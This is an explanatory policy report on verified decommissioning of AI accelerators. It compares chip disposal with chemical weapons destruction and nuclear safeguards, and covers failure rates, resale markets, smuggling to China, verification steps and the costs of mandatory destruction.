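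Twenty-five years after the agreement, most of the plutonium still existed and its owner had decided it was valuable again. An owner can reverse a declaration that something is surplus at any time before it is destroyed.

### Chemical schedules and declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and has 193 member countries. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out inspections under the treaty. Al Ramiah and colleagues name the convention, along with nuclear safeguards, as an inspiration for controlling AI hardware.

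The Convention divides chemicals of concern into three schedules, mainly according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them.

| Schedule | Examples | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, VX, sulfur mustard | A country may hold one tonne in total, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard | Countries declare plants that handle more than a set amount, from 1 kg to 1 tonne a year depending on the chemical |
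| 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Countries declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year |

The schedules determine what countries must declare and what inspectors can routinely check, but the ban is broader. Any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon if someone intends to use it as one. Chlorine is on none of the schedules because water companies and factories use so much of it, but filling a barrel bomb with it violates the Convention.

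A new member has 30 days to declare its chemical weapons, including their locations and quantities, and must submit a plan for destroying them. Inspectors then visit the stores to check the declaration, and they can seal the stores or install monitoring equipment.

### Destruction that cannot be undone

The Convention defines destruction as converting chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way" to a form unsuitable for making chemical weapons. The process must also make shells, bombs and other devices permanently unusable. Countries choose their own technology, but they can't dump weapons at sea, bury them or burn them in open pits.

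Sulfur mustard shows why "irreversible" destruction needs a definition. Hot water breaks it down into thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical that is much less dangerous but can be made back into mustard. The US Army therefore fed the resulting liquid to bacteria at its plant in Pueblo, Colorado, to break down the thiodiglycol. Workers also heated the empty shells to more than 500°C to decontaminate the metal.

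OPCW inspectors verify the destruction of weapons themselves rather than relying on a country's certificate alone. They stay at a destruction plant for as long as it is destroying weapons. They compare incoming munitions with the storage records, check seals, take samples, watch the process directly or through instruments, and confirm what comes out at the end.

Eight countries declared stockpiles totalling 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000. The Chemical Weapons Convention set a deadline of April 2007 for destroying them, with extensions to April 2012 at the latest. Russia finished in September 2017, and the United States destroyed its last rocket, filled with sarin, in July 2023. That completed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, though Japan was still clearing chemical shells that its army had abandoned in China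 during the Second World War.

In the mid-1980s, before the Convention existed, the US Army expected its programme to destroy chemical weapons to cost about $1.7 billion. It eventually cost around $40 billion, or more than $1.4 million per tonne. Leaking munitions and local opposition to incinerators caused much of the delay and expense. The two countries with the largest stockpiles missed the final deadline by five and eleven years. Other members accepted late destruction under inspection rather than confront them, which was probably the right choice.

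### Stocks that nobody declared

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, shortly after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships took them out of the country, and an American crew neutralised the most dangerous ones at sea. By January 2016 the OPCW had verified the destruction of everything Syria had declared.

However, Syria's declaration was incomplete. Inspectors found traces of nerve agents that Syria couldn't explain, and the government amended the declaration repeatedly. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin in March 2017, more than a year after the declared stock was gone. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have had links to chemical weapons, compared with the 27 that Assad had declared.

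*Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, describes how Iraq ran a large secret weapons programme, partly near research sites that the IAEA was inspecting. The inspectors had been checking the material that Iraq declared. In 1992 they also found that North Korea was hiding how much nuclear material it had produced. When they asked to visit two suspected waste sites the next year, North Korea refused.

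The main response was the additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, where they can take swabs for traces of undeclared work. This makes a hidden programme riskier, but the protocol applies only to countries that accept it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has had a stronger tool from the start, the challenge inspection, which MIRI used as the model for its own. Any member can request one at any site in another member's territory, but none did in the Convention's first 28 years. Governments may have feared a fruitless search, retaliation or exposing their intelligence sources.

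According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA applies safeguards only at selected facilities in the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, and these countries can withdraw material from safeguards. The IAEA therefore doesn't account for most of the world's weapons-grade uranium and plutonium.

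One theft from such a country shows that even declared material can disappear unnoticed. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch nuclear institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kg of 90% enriched uranium and kept it on his balcony. He took a little at a time over several months, staying within the losses of around 3% that the institute treated as normal. He took only about a twentieth of a significant quantity, but several patient thieves could have taken much more. Luch never detected the theft through its accounts. Police caught him by chance at the railway station because he was with acquaintances they suspected of stealing batteries.

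## What happens to accelerators when they are retired

Owners of AI accelerators can generally retire them without telling any government, whereas operators of nuclear plants have to account for their waste, even if they can't measure it well. Many retired chips still work, so a disposal rule would have to deal with large numbers of usable chips as well as broken ones.

### Why owners give up working chips

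Owners mostly retire accelerators because newer ones earn more, not because the old ones have broken. Zeoli (2026) reports in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Google's cloud service withdrew Nvidia's P100 in September 2026 after nine years and that Microsoft's withdrew the V100 after eight, though the chips still worked in both cases.

The cost of electricity alone rarely justifies retiring a chip. Zeoli estimates that an A100 costs about $0.40 an hour to run, of which only $0.05 is for power and most of the rest is for data-centre space. A six-year-old A100 still rents for at least $1.02 an hour, two and a half times its running cost.

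A shortage of power is a better reason to retire chips. One megawatt can supply 2,500 A100s at 400 watts each, or 1,000 B200s at 1,000 watts each, not counting the rest of the server. Together, the B200s do nearly three times as much 16-bit arithmetic. A company that can't get a bigger grid connection may therefore retire profitable chips to free up power for more profitable ones.

Some older data centres can't easily house the newest racks, which gives their owners a reason to keep old chips. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, has signed contracts for A100s that run into 2029, nine years after the model came out. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* attributes this to limited power and older infrastructure.

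Owners also keep old chips in service longer when rents are high. According to Zeoli, the price of a one-year H100 contract fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then rose 38% in five months. A slump in demand for AI could put many old chips on the second-hand market at once.

### How often chips break

People often mistake the frequent interruptions in large clusters for dead chips. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs and GPU memory stopped the work 220 times in 54 days. That works out to about nine stoppages a year per hundred chips, and Zeoli complains that people quote it as a 9% failure rate. Most memory errors need only a restart.

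Meta's later experience shows how far the number of failures can exceed the number of chips destroyed. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, expect a failure every 18 minutes at that scale, or about 29,000 a year. If each one destroyed a chip, Meta would lose nearly 30% of the cluster annually. But in a run on about 32,000 GPUs, memory faults caused 22.9% of interruptions and faulty GPU computation only 7.4%. Other causes included software bugs, maintenance and network cables.

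The best replacement figures come from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, and are the source of the 0.45% annual rate used earlier for silent chips. Operators replaced four of 448 A100s in 895 days and two of 608 H100s in 146 days, or 0.36% and 0.82% a year, but these rates are based on only six replacements. The chips were also used fairly lightly. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) found that the A100s were busy about half the time and the newly installed H100s about a fifth of the time.

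Other operators have reported more failures. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's report of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. That figure probably includes many failures in hardware other than accelerators. Failure rates also differ between chip generations. In data covering nearly seven years from Titan, a retired American supercomputer, *SSH-Net* (2026) counts 3,093 of 19,319 GPUs (16%) whose first failure was an uncorrectable memory error. Zeoli reports that only 0.4% of the newer V100s at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had such an error in five and a half years.

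The failure rate matters because an owner could hide diverted chips among the broken ones, much as Leonid Smirnov kept his uranium thefts within the losses that his institute considered normal. At a failure rate of 0.45% a year, a data centre with 100,000 chips would retire 450 broken ones, so a report of 3,000 failures would look suspicious unless inspectors accepted 3% as normal.

A broken chip may also be mostly intact. An A100 can swap up to 512 faulty rows of memory for spare ones, and Delta's engineers replace the GPU when this repeatedly fails. The part that does the arithmetic may still work perfectly. Somebody running small jobs on a single server might tolerate an unreliable chip that a company training on 100,000 chips can't.

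### When a chip is worth nothing on paper

Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over the years a company expects to use it. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a $40,000 chip with a four-year life, which adds $10,000 a year to its owner's reported expenses. If the owner assumes eight years instead, the annual expense halves and profits rise.

The biggest buyers assume a useful life of about six years when they calculate depreciation. In June 2026, 李 reported in *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, that Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet still used six years, while Amazon had cut its figure from six to five because AI technology was changing so fast. The investor Michael Burry thinks such assumptions are too generous and will understate the largest companies' depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Cooper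 (2026) is not persuaded in *Hyperscaler depreciation* that the assumptions are unreasonable.

The dispute is about profits, and neither side's number predicts when chips will leave the building. The accounting matters for tracking because a chip normally has little or no book value once its accounting life ends, even if a dealer would pay thousands of dollars for it. If someone steals it, the company may have almost no loss to report. A financial audit is therefore least likely to detect missing chips at the age when many chips change hands.

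### How many will retire

There seems to be no public count of retired accelerators, so any forecast has to start from the number in use. Zeoli calculates that if that number grows by 50% a year, 61% of chips are two years old or younger. The table applies the same growth rate to the 20.2 million frontier chips Koopmanschap and Barten counted and assumes that every chip retires at the same age.

| Age at retirement | Retired in the first year | Retired in the first three years |
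|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2.5 million | 11.8 million |
| 6 years | 970,000 | 4.6 million |
| 8 years | 410,000 | 1.9 million |

These numbers are rough and may be too high, because sales have grown faster than 50% in some years, which would leave fewer chips old enough to retire. But even 410,000 is about three times the estimated 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024.

First owners may replace their chips well before the chips wear out. Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) puts the replacement cycle at under three years, down from five, and reports that brokers are already offering H100s installed in 2024. The company follows the used-hardware trade closely but may be inclined to exaggerate how many chips are reaching the market. Its account is compatible with Zeoli's, because a chip that one company sells after three years could run for five more at another.

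### Where the chips go

A retired chip can take several routes, and most of them lead back to use.

| Route | Who vouches for it | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty return | The supplier | A unit came back, but not what happened to it next |
| Lighter work | The owner | The chip should still be on site |
| Resale | The seller or broker | Who paid, and perhaps the chip's condition |
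| Refurbishment | The workshop | The chip works again |
| Parts recovery | The dismantler | Someone took the equipment apart |
| Shredding and recycling | The contractor | The contractor says it destroyed the listed items |

Nvidia usually replaces chips that fail under warranty, which normally lasts three years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report. The supplier then becomes responsible for the failed chip, so for the first few years a regulator could learn more about broken chips from Nvidia and the server makers than from thousands of data centres.

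Redeployment is the simplest route because the chip stays with its owner. A company may move it from training to running finished models, or to smaller jobs. According to Zeoli, Alphabet's head of AI infrastructure said in October 2025 that seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were running at full capacity. No outsider certifies such a move, and without a registry, only the owner's asset list shows where the chip went.

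Resale can involve very large lots. In October 2026 a dealer called Core 4 Solutions listed a decommissioned supercomputer with 9,600 A100s on eBay for $59.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. At realistic speeds, that machine could reach the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about ten days. There is no sign that the dealer did anything wrong.

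Dedicated marketplaces are also appearing. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reported the launch of one in July. Another, Stoa, promises buyers and sellers "verified counterparties". Verification should keep out some frauds, though a front company can be properly registered and have real money. These marketplaces could help regulators more than scattered brokers do, because they could record each trade and ask the buyer where the chips will go.

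### What an old chip fetches

Published prices for used A100s vary more than threefold. In April 2026, Standard Mobile Company put them at $2,800 to $4,500, compared with $10,000 to $15,000 new in 2023. The eBay lot works out to about $6,200 per A100, including racks and ordinary processors. Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware* shows $9,490 for the 80-gigabyte version.

Stoa shows a price of $25,860 for an H100 but does not make clear whether the chip is new or used, and it labels some prices on the same page as illustrative. All of these are asking prices or market estimates rather than completed sales. Rajgopal describes the market for used AI chips as thin, with prices that swing between shortages and gluts.

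Even at the lowest price, owners have a strong reason not to destroy their chips. Shredding 10,000 working A100s would mean giving up at least $28 million, and selling the scrap metal would recover very little of that.

### Rules that protect data

American companies that dispose of computers already follow detailed rules, but these mostly protect the data on the machines. The main reference is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, which NIST, the US standards agency, revised in September 2025. It defines sanitization as making access to the data on a device "infeasible for a given level of effort".

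Cyber Compliance Watch summarises the three methods. To "clear" a device, its owner overwrites the storage that users can access. To "purge" it, the owner uses stronger techniques, such as erasing the key to encrypted data, that should prevent even a laboratory from recovering the data. To "destroy" it, the owner makes the storage unusable, for example by shredding or burning it. The first two methods normally leave the device reusable, which is often why owners choose them.

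The guidance has even less effect on accelerators than on most hardware. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and customers' files are mostly on separate drives in the server. A company can therefore comply fully by shredding the drives, and still sell the accelerators.

Contractors issue certificates for this work. *NIST SP 800-88 r2*, a page by the American firm Data Destruction Inc., explains that each of the firm's certificates of destruction names the relevant NIST category and section. This is useful evidence for a bank that has to show it protected customers' records. But a certificate covers only the items listed on it, which may be the drives alone, and it usually comes from the contractor the owner paid. An inspector who wanted proof that 500 accelerators had been destroyed would need their identifiers and an independent witness.

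### Rules that protect the environment

Recyclers can also seek certification for their premises and methods. The two best-known standards in the United States are R2, short for Responsible Recycling, and e-Stewards. Auditors check matters such as workers' safety, data security and where a recycler sends its materials. Both standards allow reuse, and R2 requires recyclers to favour it over scrapping equipment where possible. An R2-certified recycler that repairs and sells an H100 is therefore following this rule.

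Auditors' checks on downstream buyers could help with tracking, since a recycler has to know which firms handle its waste. However, the auditors certify the company and its procedures, not what happens to each chip.

Since 1 January 2025, the Basel Convention, a treaty on trade in waste, has required an exporting country to notify the importing country and get its written consent before any shipment of electronic waste. Countries that the shipment passes through may also have to agree. Basel Action Network's *Frequently Asked Questions About the New e-Waste Controls* (2024) notes that the treaty had not strictly controlled non-hazardous electronic waste before then.

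The shipment must also carry a document from the start of its journey to the point of disposal. This requirement is close to a chain of custody, and is perhaps the most useful feature for a chip disposal rule to copy. But the treaty covers only waste, and countries disagree about when used equipment counts as waste, for example when it is sent abroad for repair. Exporting the fragments of a shredded H100 requires consent under the treaty, but exporting a working one for reuse may not.

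The United States has never joined the Basel Convention, which generally bans trade in electronic waste between members and non-members unless they have a separate agreement. *Basel Convention E-Amendments Set to Enter into Force on January 1, 2025* predicted that the amendments would significantly restrict the markets for American exports. The amendments might also tempt some exporters to describe scrap as equipment for reuse. From January 2027, a European Union regulation on EUR-Lex extends prior consent to all electronic waste moved between member states.

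US export controls still apply to used chips, but a customs officer who checks only the waste documents would be screening for pollution rather than the chips' computing power.

### The repair shops in Shenzhen

Demand in China shows that broken AI chips still have value. In July 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen small companies in China were repairing advanced Nvidia chips that the United States had banned from export there. Two companies in Shenzhen mainly repaired H100s and A100s. One could repair up to 500 AI chips a month and had a room that could hold 256 servers for testing them. The other could repair up to 200 a month.

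The first shop charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip, and the second charged about 10% of the original price. Their services included diagnosing memory faults, repairing circuit boards and replacing broken parts. Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted products in China, and it told Reuters that using them without its support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". But the number of customers suggests that using them this way is viable, and paying $2,800 to repair a chip worth more than $20,000 is a good investment if the repair lasts.

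Sources at the shops told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair. This range looks much worse than Delta's figures and is not a reliable guide to how long accelerators last elsewhere, because repairers see only the chips that fail, and many of those had run day and night for years.

The Reuters report also does not prove that retired chips are leaking into China. The H100 had never been legally on sale there when Reuters published its story, so the ones in the shops had presumably been smuggled in, but many seem to have worn out after they arrived. The A100 had been on sale for more than two years before the ban in 2022, so some of those were probably bought legally. Reuters did establish that Chinese workshops can return broken accelerators to service in useful numbers. The two shops together could handle 8,400 a year. If an American owner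 sells "dead" chips for parts, someone may therefore repair them and put them back into use.

### How much leakage comes from retired chips

The reward for smuggling old chips rose in 2026. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported in June that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price in China, to as much as $82,000. Buyers were also adapting gaming GPUs for AI work. At the price in the eBay listing, eight A100s and their share of the other equipment would cost about $50,000. If the Chinese servers also held eight chips, the markup was around 65%, compared with the 50% markup that buyers paid for new B200s in 2025.

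Tighter enforcement against new chips may therefore be pushing smugglers towards used ones, which are easier to buy quietly. Chinese buyers can't have bought all of these A100s straight from the factory, because Nvidia moved on to newer models long ago. But some of the servers may have been in China since before the ban and been resold there.

Nobody appears to have measured how many smuggled chips were retired. Estimates of total smuggling don't separate used chips from new, and the largest US prosecutions concern servers that buyers ordered from suppliers. The 400 A100s in the Tampa case were an old model, but they may never have been used. The documented number of retired American chips that reached China is therefore close to zero, but this may only be because investigators haven't looked for them.

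The potential number is much larger. If 970,000 chips were retired in a year and 5% of them ended up in China, that would be about 48,500, a third of the estimate for all smuggling in 2024. The original owner might have recorded each one only as a lawful sale to an American dealer.

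## How verified decommissioning of accelerators would work

*Superintelligence Strategy* has only one sentence on the verified decommissioning of inoperable or obsolete chips. Hendrycks and colleagues don't specify who would verify it, how to destroy the chip, or whether an owner could openly sell an old chip that still works. Elsewhere they class the task as a "wicked" problem, one with ambiguous requirements, where attempted solutions can create new difficulties. They regard adding location features to a chip's firmware as a "tame" technical problem.

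Other researchers have worked out parts of a procedure, but nobody appears to have published a complete one. The earliest part is in Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), published two years before *Superintelligence Strategy*. Baker imagined a treaty that allowed advanced AI chips only in factories, data centres, stores and "elimination facilities", or in transit between them. Inspectors would watch the chips being destroyed, with unattended cameras as a further check, because an owner might falsely claim to have melted them. He offered this to illustrate what arms-control methods could do, not as a recommendation.

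In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed a US registry to which owners would report chips they had resold, destroyed or lost. Inspectors would then check a random sample of registered chips. The paper includes no check on reports of destruction, which is a weakness because a chip reported as destroyed would presumably be excluded from the sampling.

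MIRI's draft treaty has the most detailed rules for decommissioning chips. Owners couldn't destroy chips without oversight, and they would have to use approved methods and send the treaty body a certificate for each destruction. They also couldn't sell or salvage parts from retired chips without permission. But the draft leaves the methods to an annex that nobody has written.

### From declaration to destruction

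Suppose a technician at a large data centre removes an H100 that won't start. The owner declares the fault to the registry, with the chip's identifier and location. Baker suggests that sites might have to keep every chip for a minimum period after receiving it, because otherwise they could answer any request to see a chip by claiming to have just shipped it. No published design sets a deadline for declaring a dead chip, and an owner who gets nothing for one may leave it on a shelf. Governments could solve this by paying a little for broken chips, as MIRI suggests.

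Someone has to prove the identity of each chip handed over for destruction, and this matters more than whether the chip works. If an inspector shreds a working H100 by mistake, it is out of circulation anyway, but an owner who hands over a fake can still sell the real one.

Avellar and Grunewald would use serial numbers only as a first screen, then have the chip sign a message with its built-in key. The signature check should work for an obsolete chip, and perhaps for a broken one if the fault is in the memory. A completely dead chip can't sign, and nobody seems to have published a reliable way to identify one. Aarne and Petrie would image a small sample of newly made chips in great detail to check that they match the approved design. The same equipment could distinguish a dead H100 from a replica, but not one H100 from another. To identify individual dead chips, the packaging plant would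 probably have to photograph or X-ray every chip when it was new and record small flaws that a forger couldn't copy.

The chip then travels to the place where it will be destroyed. Aarne and Petrie would send failed devices to a trusted facility. They also propose tamper-evident packaging for new devices that move between factories, which would suit failed ones too. Baker suggests video surveillance throughout the journey. Checking the chip's identity before sealing the box and again on arrival would be sensible, because a driver could otherwise swap the chip. A large data centre could avoid the journey by having a mobile shredder visit.

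At the facility, a witness whom the owner neither chose nor paid would watch the destruction. Sending a witness to every small site would be expensive. Avellar and Grunewald describe live video inspections in which an auditor gives staff unpredictable instructions, such as holding up a code, to show that the video isn't a recording or AI-generated. They designed these inspections to locate chips in data centres. Video is riskier for witnessing destruction, because an inspector who doubts a chip count can recount the chips but can't re-inspect chips that have reportedly been reduced to dust.

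Finally, the registry marks the chip as destroyed. It should keep the entry, so that if the chip's key is ever used to sign another message, investigators will know whose destruction certificate was false. Under Belfield's rule that the latest holder is responsible for a diverted chip, the owner would presumably remain liable until the facility signed for the chip. The registry also needs to treat lost chips more strictly than destroyed ones, because otherwise an owner could divert a chip and close its entry by reporting it lost.

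### Which parts to destroy

An accelerator has several valuable parts. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, the processor, the memory and the interposer (the layer that connects them) can be separated, and someone might take an accelerator apart and reassemble it to get around its security. The paper cites reports from November 2023 of assembly lines rebuilding gaming graphics cards for AI data centres.

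The processor die is the most important part to destroy, because it does the arithmetic and very few factories can make one. The stacked memory is also worth destroying, since the United States controls its export even when it is sold separately. The circuit board does no AI arithmetic, but a workshop can pair a good board with a good processor whose own board has failed. If 100 accelerators fail, half because of the board and half because of the processor or memory, a workshop that could move processors and their memory between boards might get up to 50 working accelerators from them.

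Drilling a hole in the board or cutting off its connectors is not enough. Shredding works only if the pieces are small enough. An H100's die is roughly 3 cm across, so a shredder that lets through 4 cm pieces could leave one whole. A shredder that cuts everything to 2 cm would break the die but might leave some of the memory stacks intact, since they are about 1 cm across. A rule would have to specify the maximum piece size, and no published proposal does.

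### 500 chips that weren't dead

The owner of a cluster of 100,000 H100s might declare 5% of them dead each year. If 10% of those 5,000 declarations are false, the owner can sell 500 working chips, enough for about 62 eight-chip servers. The chips would be worth $10 million at $20,000 per chip. MIRI's draft treaty limits training to 10^24 operations, which the 500 chips could reach in about 58 days at realistic speeds.

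The 5% matches an estimate that CNAS made in 2023, before anyone had published failure rates for recent chips in heavy use. Nvidia's specification for the A100 implied that about 0.92% would fail each year. The working paper multiplied this by about five because GPUs in the Titan supercomputer had failed about five times as often as their specification implied. Researchers later measured a failure rate of 0.45% a year at the Delta supercomputer, which suggests that 5% is too high, though Delta's chips were not very busy.

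If the true failure rate were 0.45%, an owner who wanted to sell another 500 chips would have to report more than twice the expected number of failures. If the true rate were 4.5%, the same fraud would raise the reported rate only to 5%, and probably nobody would notice. Regulators could make this fraud much harder by collecting each model's failure rate from manufacturers' warranty records.

If a witness has to see every chip destroyed, an owner who wants to secretly keep 500 of 5,000 chips needs 500 substitutes to put in the shredder. These might be replicas, like those in the Super Micro case, or relabelled dead chips from a repair shop. An inspector who closely examined 29 of the 5,000 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one substitute, assuming the inspector could always recognise one. If the owner substituted only 50, the inspector would have to examine about 290 for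 the same chance.

CNAS expected staff to need less than ten minutes to check a chip's identity and look for tampering. At ten minutes each, one inspector could check 5,000 chips in about 104 eight-hour days.

### Alternatives to the shredder

Shredding is not the only way to stop a retired chip from leaking.

| Option | Can someone undo it? | Main cost | How an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
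| Shredding | No | The chip's resale value | Confirm its identity, then watch |
| Electronic disabling | Perhaps, and the parts survive | New chip designs | With difficulty, because a temporary lock looks like a permanent one |
| Manufacturer buy-back | Yes, until the maker destroys the chip | The price paid to owners | Audit a few companies |
| Monitored use | Yes | Inspections for the rest of the chip's life | Count and test the chips repeatedly |

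Disabling retired accelerators electronically would require a lock that nobody could reverse, perhaps one that burns out part of the circuit. Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips that stop working without fresh authorisation to a stolen iPhone that its owner deactivates remotely, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building such a switch into the chip itself. This would not be enough for disposal, because an authority that can withhold authorisation can also restore it. Aarne and Petrie would test the self-disabling mechanism on about one in 1,000 finished devices.

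Even a perfect lock would do little about the chips now nearing retirement, which don't have one. It also wouldn't work on a dead chip that can't receive the command, and it would leave the memory and board reusable.

A buy-back program could use the channel through which Nvidia already replaces broken chips. IAPS's 2023 report *AI chip smuggling into China* cites someone involved in a large order of Nvidia GPUs, whose only contact with the company after the purchase was to get broken chips replaced. Nvidia also has the factory records and test equipment to identify its own products. However, its motives would be mixed, because the old chips it withdrew would no longer compete with its new ones. Those mixed motives and the Taiwanese case against one of its managers are both reasons to have an outside witness watch Nvidia destroy the chips.

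Monitored use preserves the most value. Under MIRI's draft, owners could keep their chips and use them remotely after moving them to a monitored site. To make this safer, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests allowing fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but severely limiting the data going in and out. The group could still run a finished model and send text to users, but it couldn't efficiently join a large training run spread over many groups. This would suit old chips well if the aim is to limit training, but it would do much less to stop someone who only wanted to run a dangerous model.

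Dead and obsolete chips need different treatment, although *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions them together. A dead chip is worth little to an honest owner and can't report its location, so shredding is the obvious choice. An obsolete chip that still works can stay in the registry under a new owner's name. Hendrycks and colleagues want to prevent quiet resale, which doesn't rule out recorded sales to vetted buyers.

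### When control should end

Every chip eventually becomes too slow to be worth tracking individually. The table shows the peak 16-bit speeds of four generations of Nvidia chips and how many of each would match 16 H100s, the threshold above which MIRI's draft requires monitoring.

| Chip and launch year | Trillion operations a second | Number equal to one B200 | Number with the speed of 16 H100s | Number with the memory of 16 H100s |
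|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (32 GB), 2017 | 125 | 18 | 127 | 40 |
| A100 (80 GB), 2020 | 312 | 7.2 | 51 | 16 |
| H100 (80 GB), 2022 | 989 | 2.3 | 16 | 16 |
| B200, 2024 | 2,250 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The last column matters because MIRI's limit applies to memory as well as speed, to prevent secret training across many small clusters. An A100 has less than a third of the H100's speed but can have the same amount of memory, so 17 of the larger-memory A100s need monitoring just as 17 H100s do, even though the A100 is two years older.

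Old chips are easier to detect in use. A100s need nearly three times as much power as B200s for the same work, so a secret site full of them would need a larger electricity supply and more cooling.

A fixed threshold is the simplest way to decide which chips to release from controls. The main US threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. The V100 has a TPP of 2,000, so it falls outside the AI chip controls. The A100, at 4,992, is just above the threshold and would still be controlled in 2040. Since almost every new data-centre chip would be controlled and none would ever be released, regulators would have to oversee the disposal of more and more hardware that few people wanted.

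In the 1990s, according to IAPS, critics argued that US controls on high-performance computers soon became outdated because the technology was moving so fast, and that buyers could link several weaker machines together instead. The reporting requirement that accompanied those controls is no longer in use.

The alternative is a threshold that rises as new chips get faster. For example, a chip could be released from controls once it is less than a tenth as fast as the best chip on sale. The V100, which has one-eighteenth of the B200's speed, would be released, while the A100 would stay controlled for a little longer. Speeds doubled about every 20 months between the V100 and the B200. At that rate, a chip would be released about five and a half years after it was the fastest available.

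Many large companies depreciate their chips over about six years. If they also retired the chips at that age, controls on most of them would have ended before disposal. The disposal rule would then apply mainly to chips that broke or were replaced early.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the aim of the controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that governance doesn't need to cover all hardware, because the ungoverned share falls as new, governed chips arrive. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued for five years, today's stock would make up less than 2% of the total, even if every chip still worked. This is a good reason for a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival to leave old chips ungoverned.

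A moving threshold could still release a large amount of computing power from control at once. If 970,000 A100s left control in one year and all of them went to China, they would add about 306,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025. This case is extreme, but it suggests that regulators should keep recording large sales after they stop tracking individual chips. A laboratory could then buy one old A100 without paperwork, while a dealer selling 1,000 would have to name the buyer.

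The case for a moving threshold is much weaker under a treaty like MIRI's, because a forbidden training run takes the same number of operations however fast the newest chips become. MIRI thinks it may even have to lower its limit from 16 H100-equivalents to eight. Aarne and Petrie disagree with this kind of fixed limit. They think governing the moving frontier will probably be enough, because the developers with the most chips will keep the most capable models and can use them to build defences. Their argument depends on defenders acting in time and on a defence existing for each new danger. Someone who doubts either should prefer a fixed threshold, even though it means more disposal work.

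The choice between the one-tenth rule and a fixed threshold also affects one of Baker's cheaper ideas, storing chips until they are unusable or obsolete instead of closely monitoring their destruction. A three-year-old chip would need about two and a half years in storage under the one-tenth rule, but might never be released under a fixed threshold.

### The price of mandatory destruction

Destroying dead chips would be cheap if few failed each year. At a 0.45% annual failure rate, about 91,000 of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips would need processing. CNAS put shipping within a continent at $50 per chip, and ten minutes of inspection per chip would cost about $31 if an inspector costs $300,000 a year. The total would be about $7 million a year, not counting shredders or laboratory tests. At a 5% failure rate, it would be about $82 million. That would be a lot for BIS, even if it received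 the $450 million that Avellar and Grunewald report the Trump administration has requested for fiscal year 2027.

Destroying working chips would be far more expensive. In the earlier example, owners retired 970,000 chips in a year and 5% of them leaked to China. At $2,800 each, the lowest published A100 price, destroying them all would cost the owners about $2.7 billion, or $56,000 for each chip kept out of China. That is twenty times the price of a chip, because only one in twenty would have leaked. The 48,500 leaked A100s would have given China the equivalent of only about 15,000 H100s.

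The 5% is a guess, and the real share could be higher. Epoch AI based one of its two estimates of smuggling on a database of allegations from 2024 and 2025, adjusted for unreported cases. Smuggling a chip that its owner had written off would be unlikely to prompt an allegation, so more retired chips could leak than the known cases suggest. But even if half of all retired chips leaked, each leak prevented would cost $5,600 in lost value.

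Recording sales would be much cheaper than destroying billions of dollars' worth of working hardware. CNAS estimated that a registry would cost about $12 million a year, including 5,000 random inspections. It designed the inspections to detect the loss of 10,000 or more chips, so they would miss many smaller losses. Still, for export controls, a registry seems much better value than destruction.

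The environmental case against destruction is less clear. Shredding a working chip wastes the materials and energy that went into making it, and somebody may have to buy a new one. But old chips use more electricity than new ones for the same work, so running them for years also harms the environment.

If mandatory destruction emptied the second-hand market, universities and small firms would suffer most, because used chips are often the only ones they can afford. At the rents and running costs that Zeoli reports, a laboratory that bought a used A100 for $2,800 would recover the price in saved rent after about six months of continuous use. Without a second-hand market, the laboratory would have to rent or buy new.

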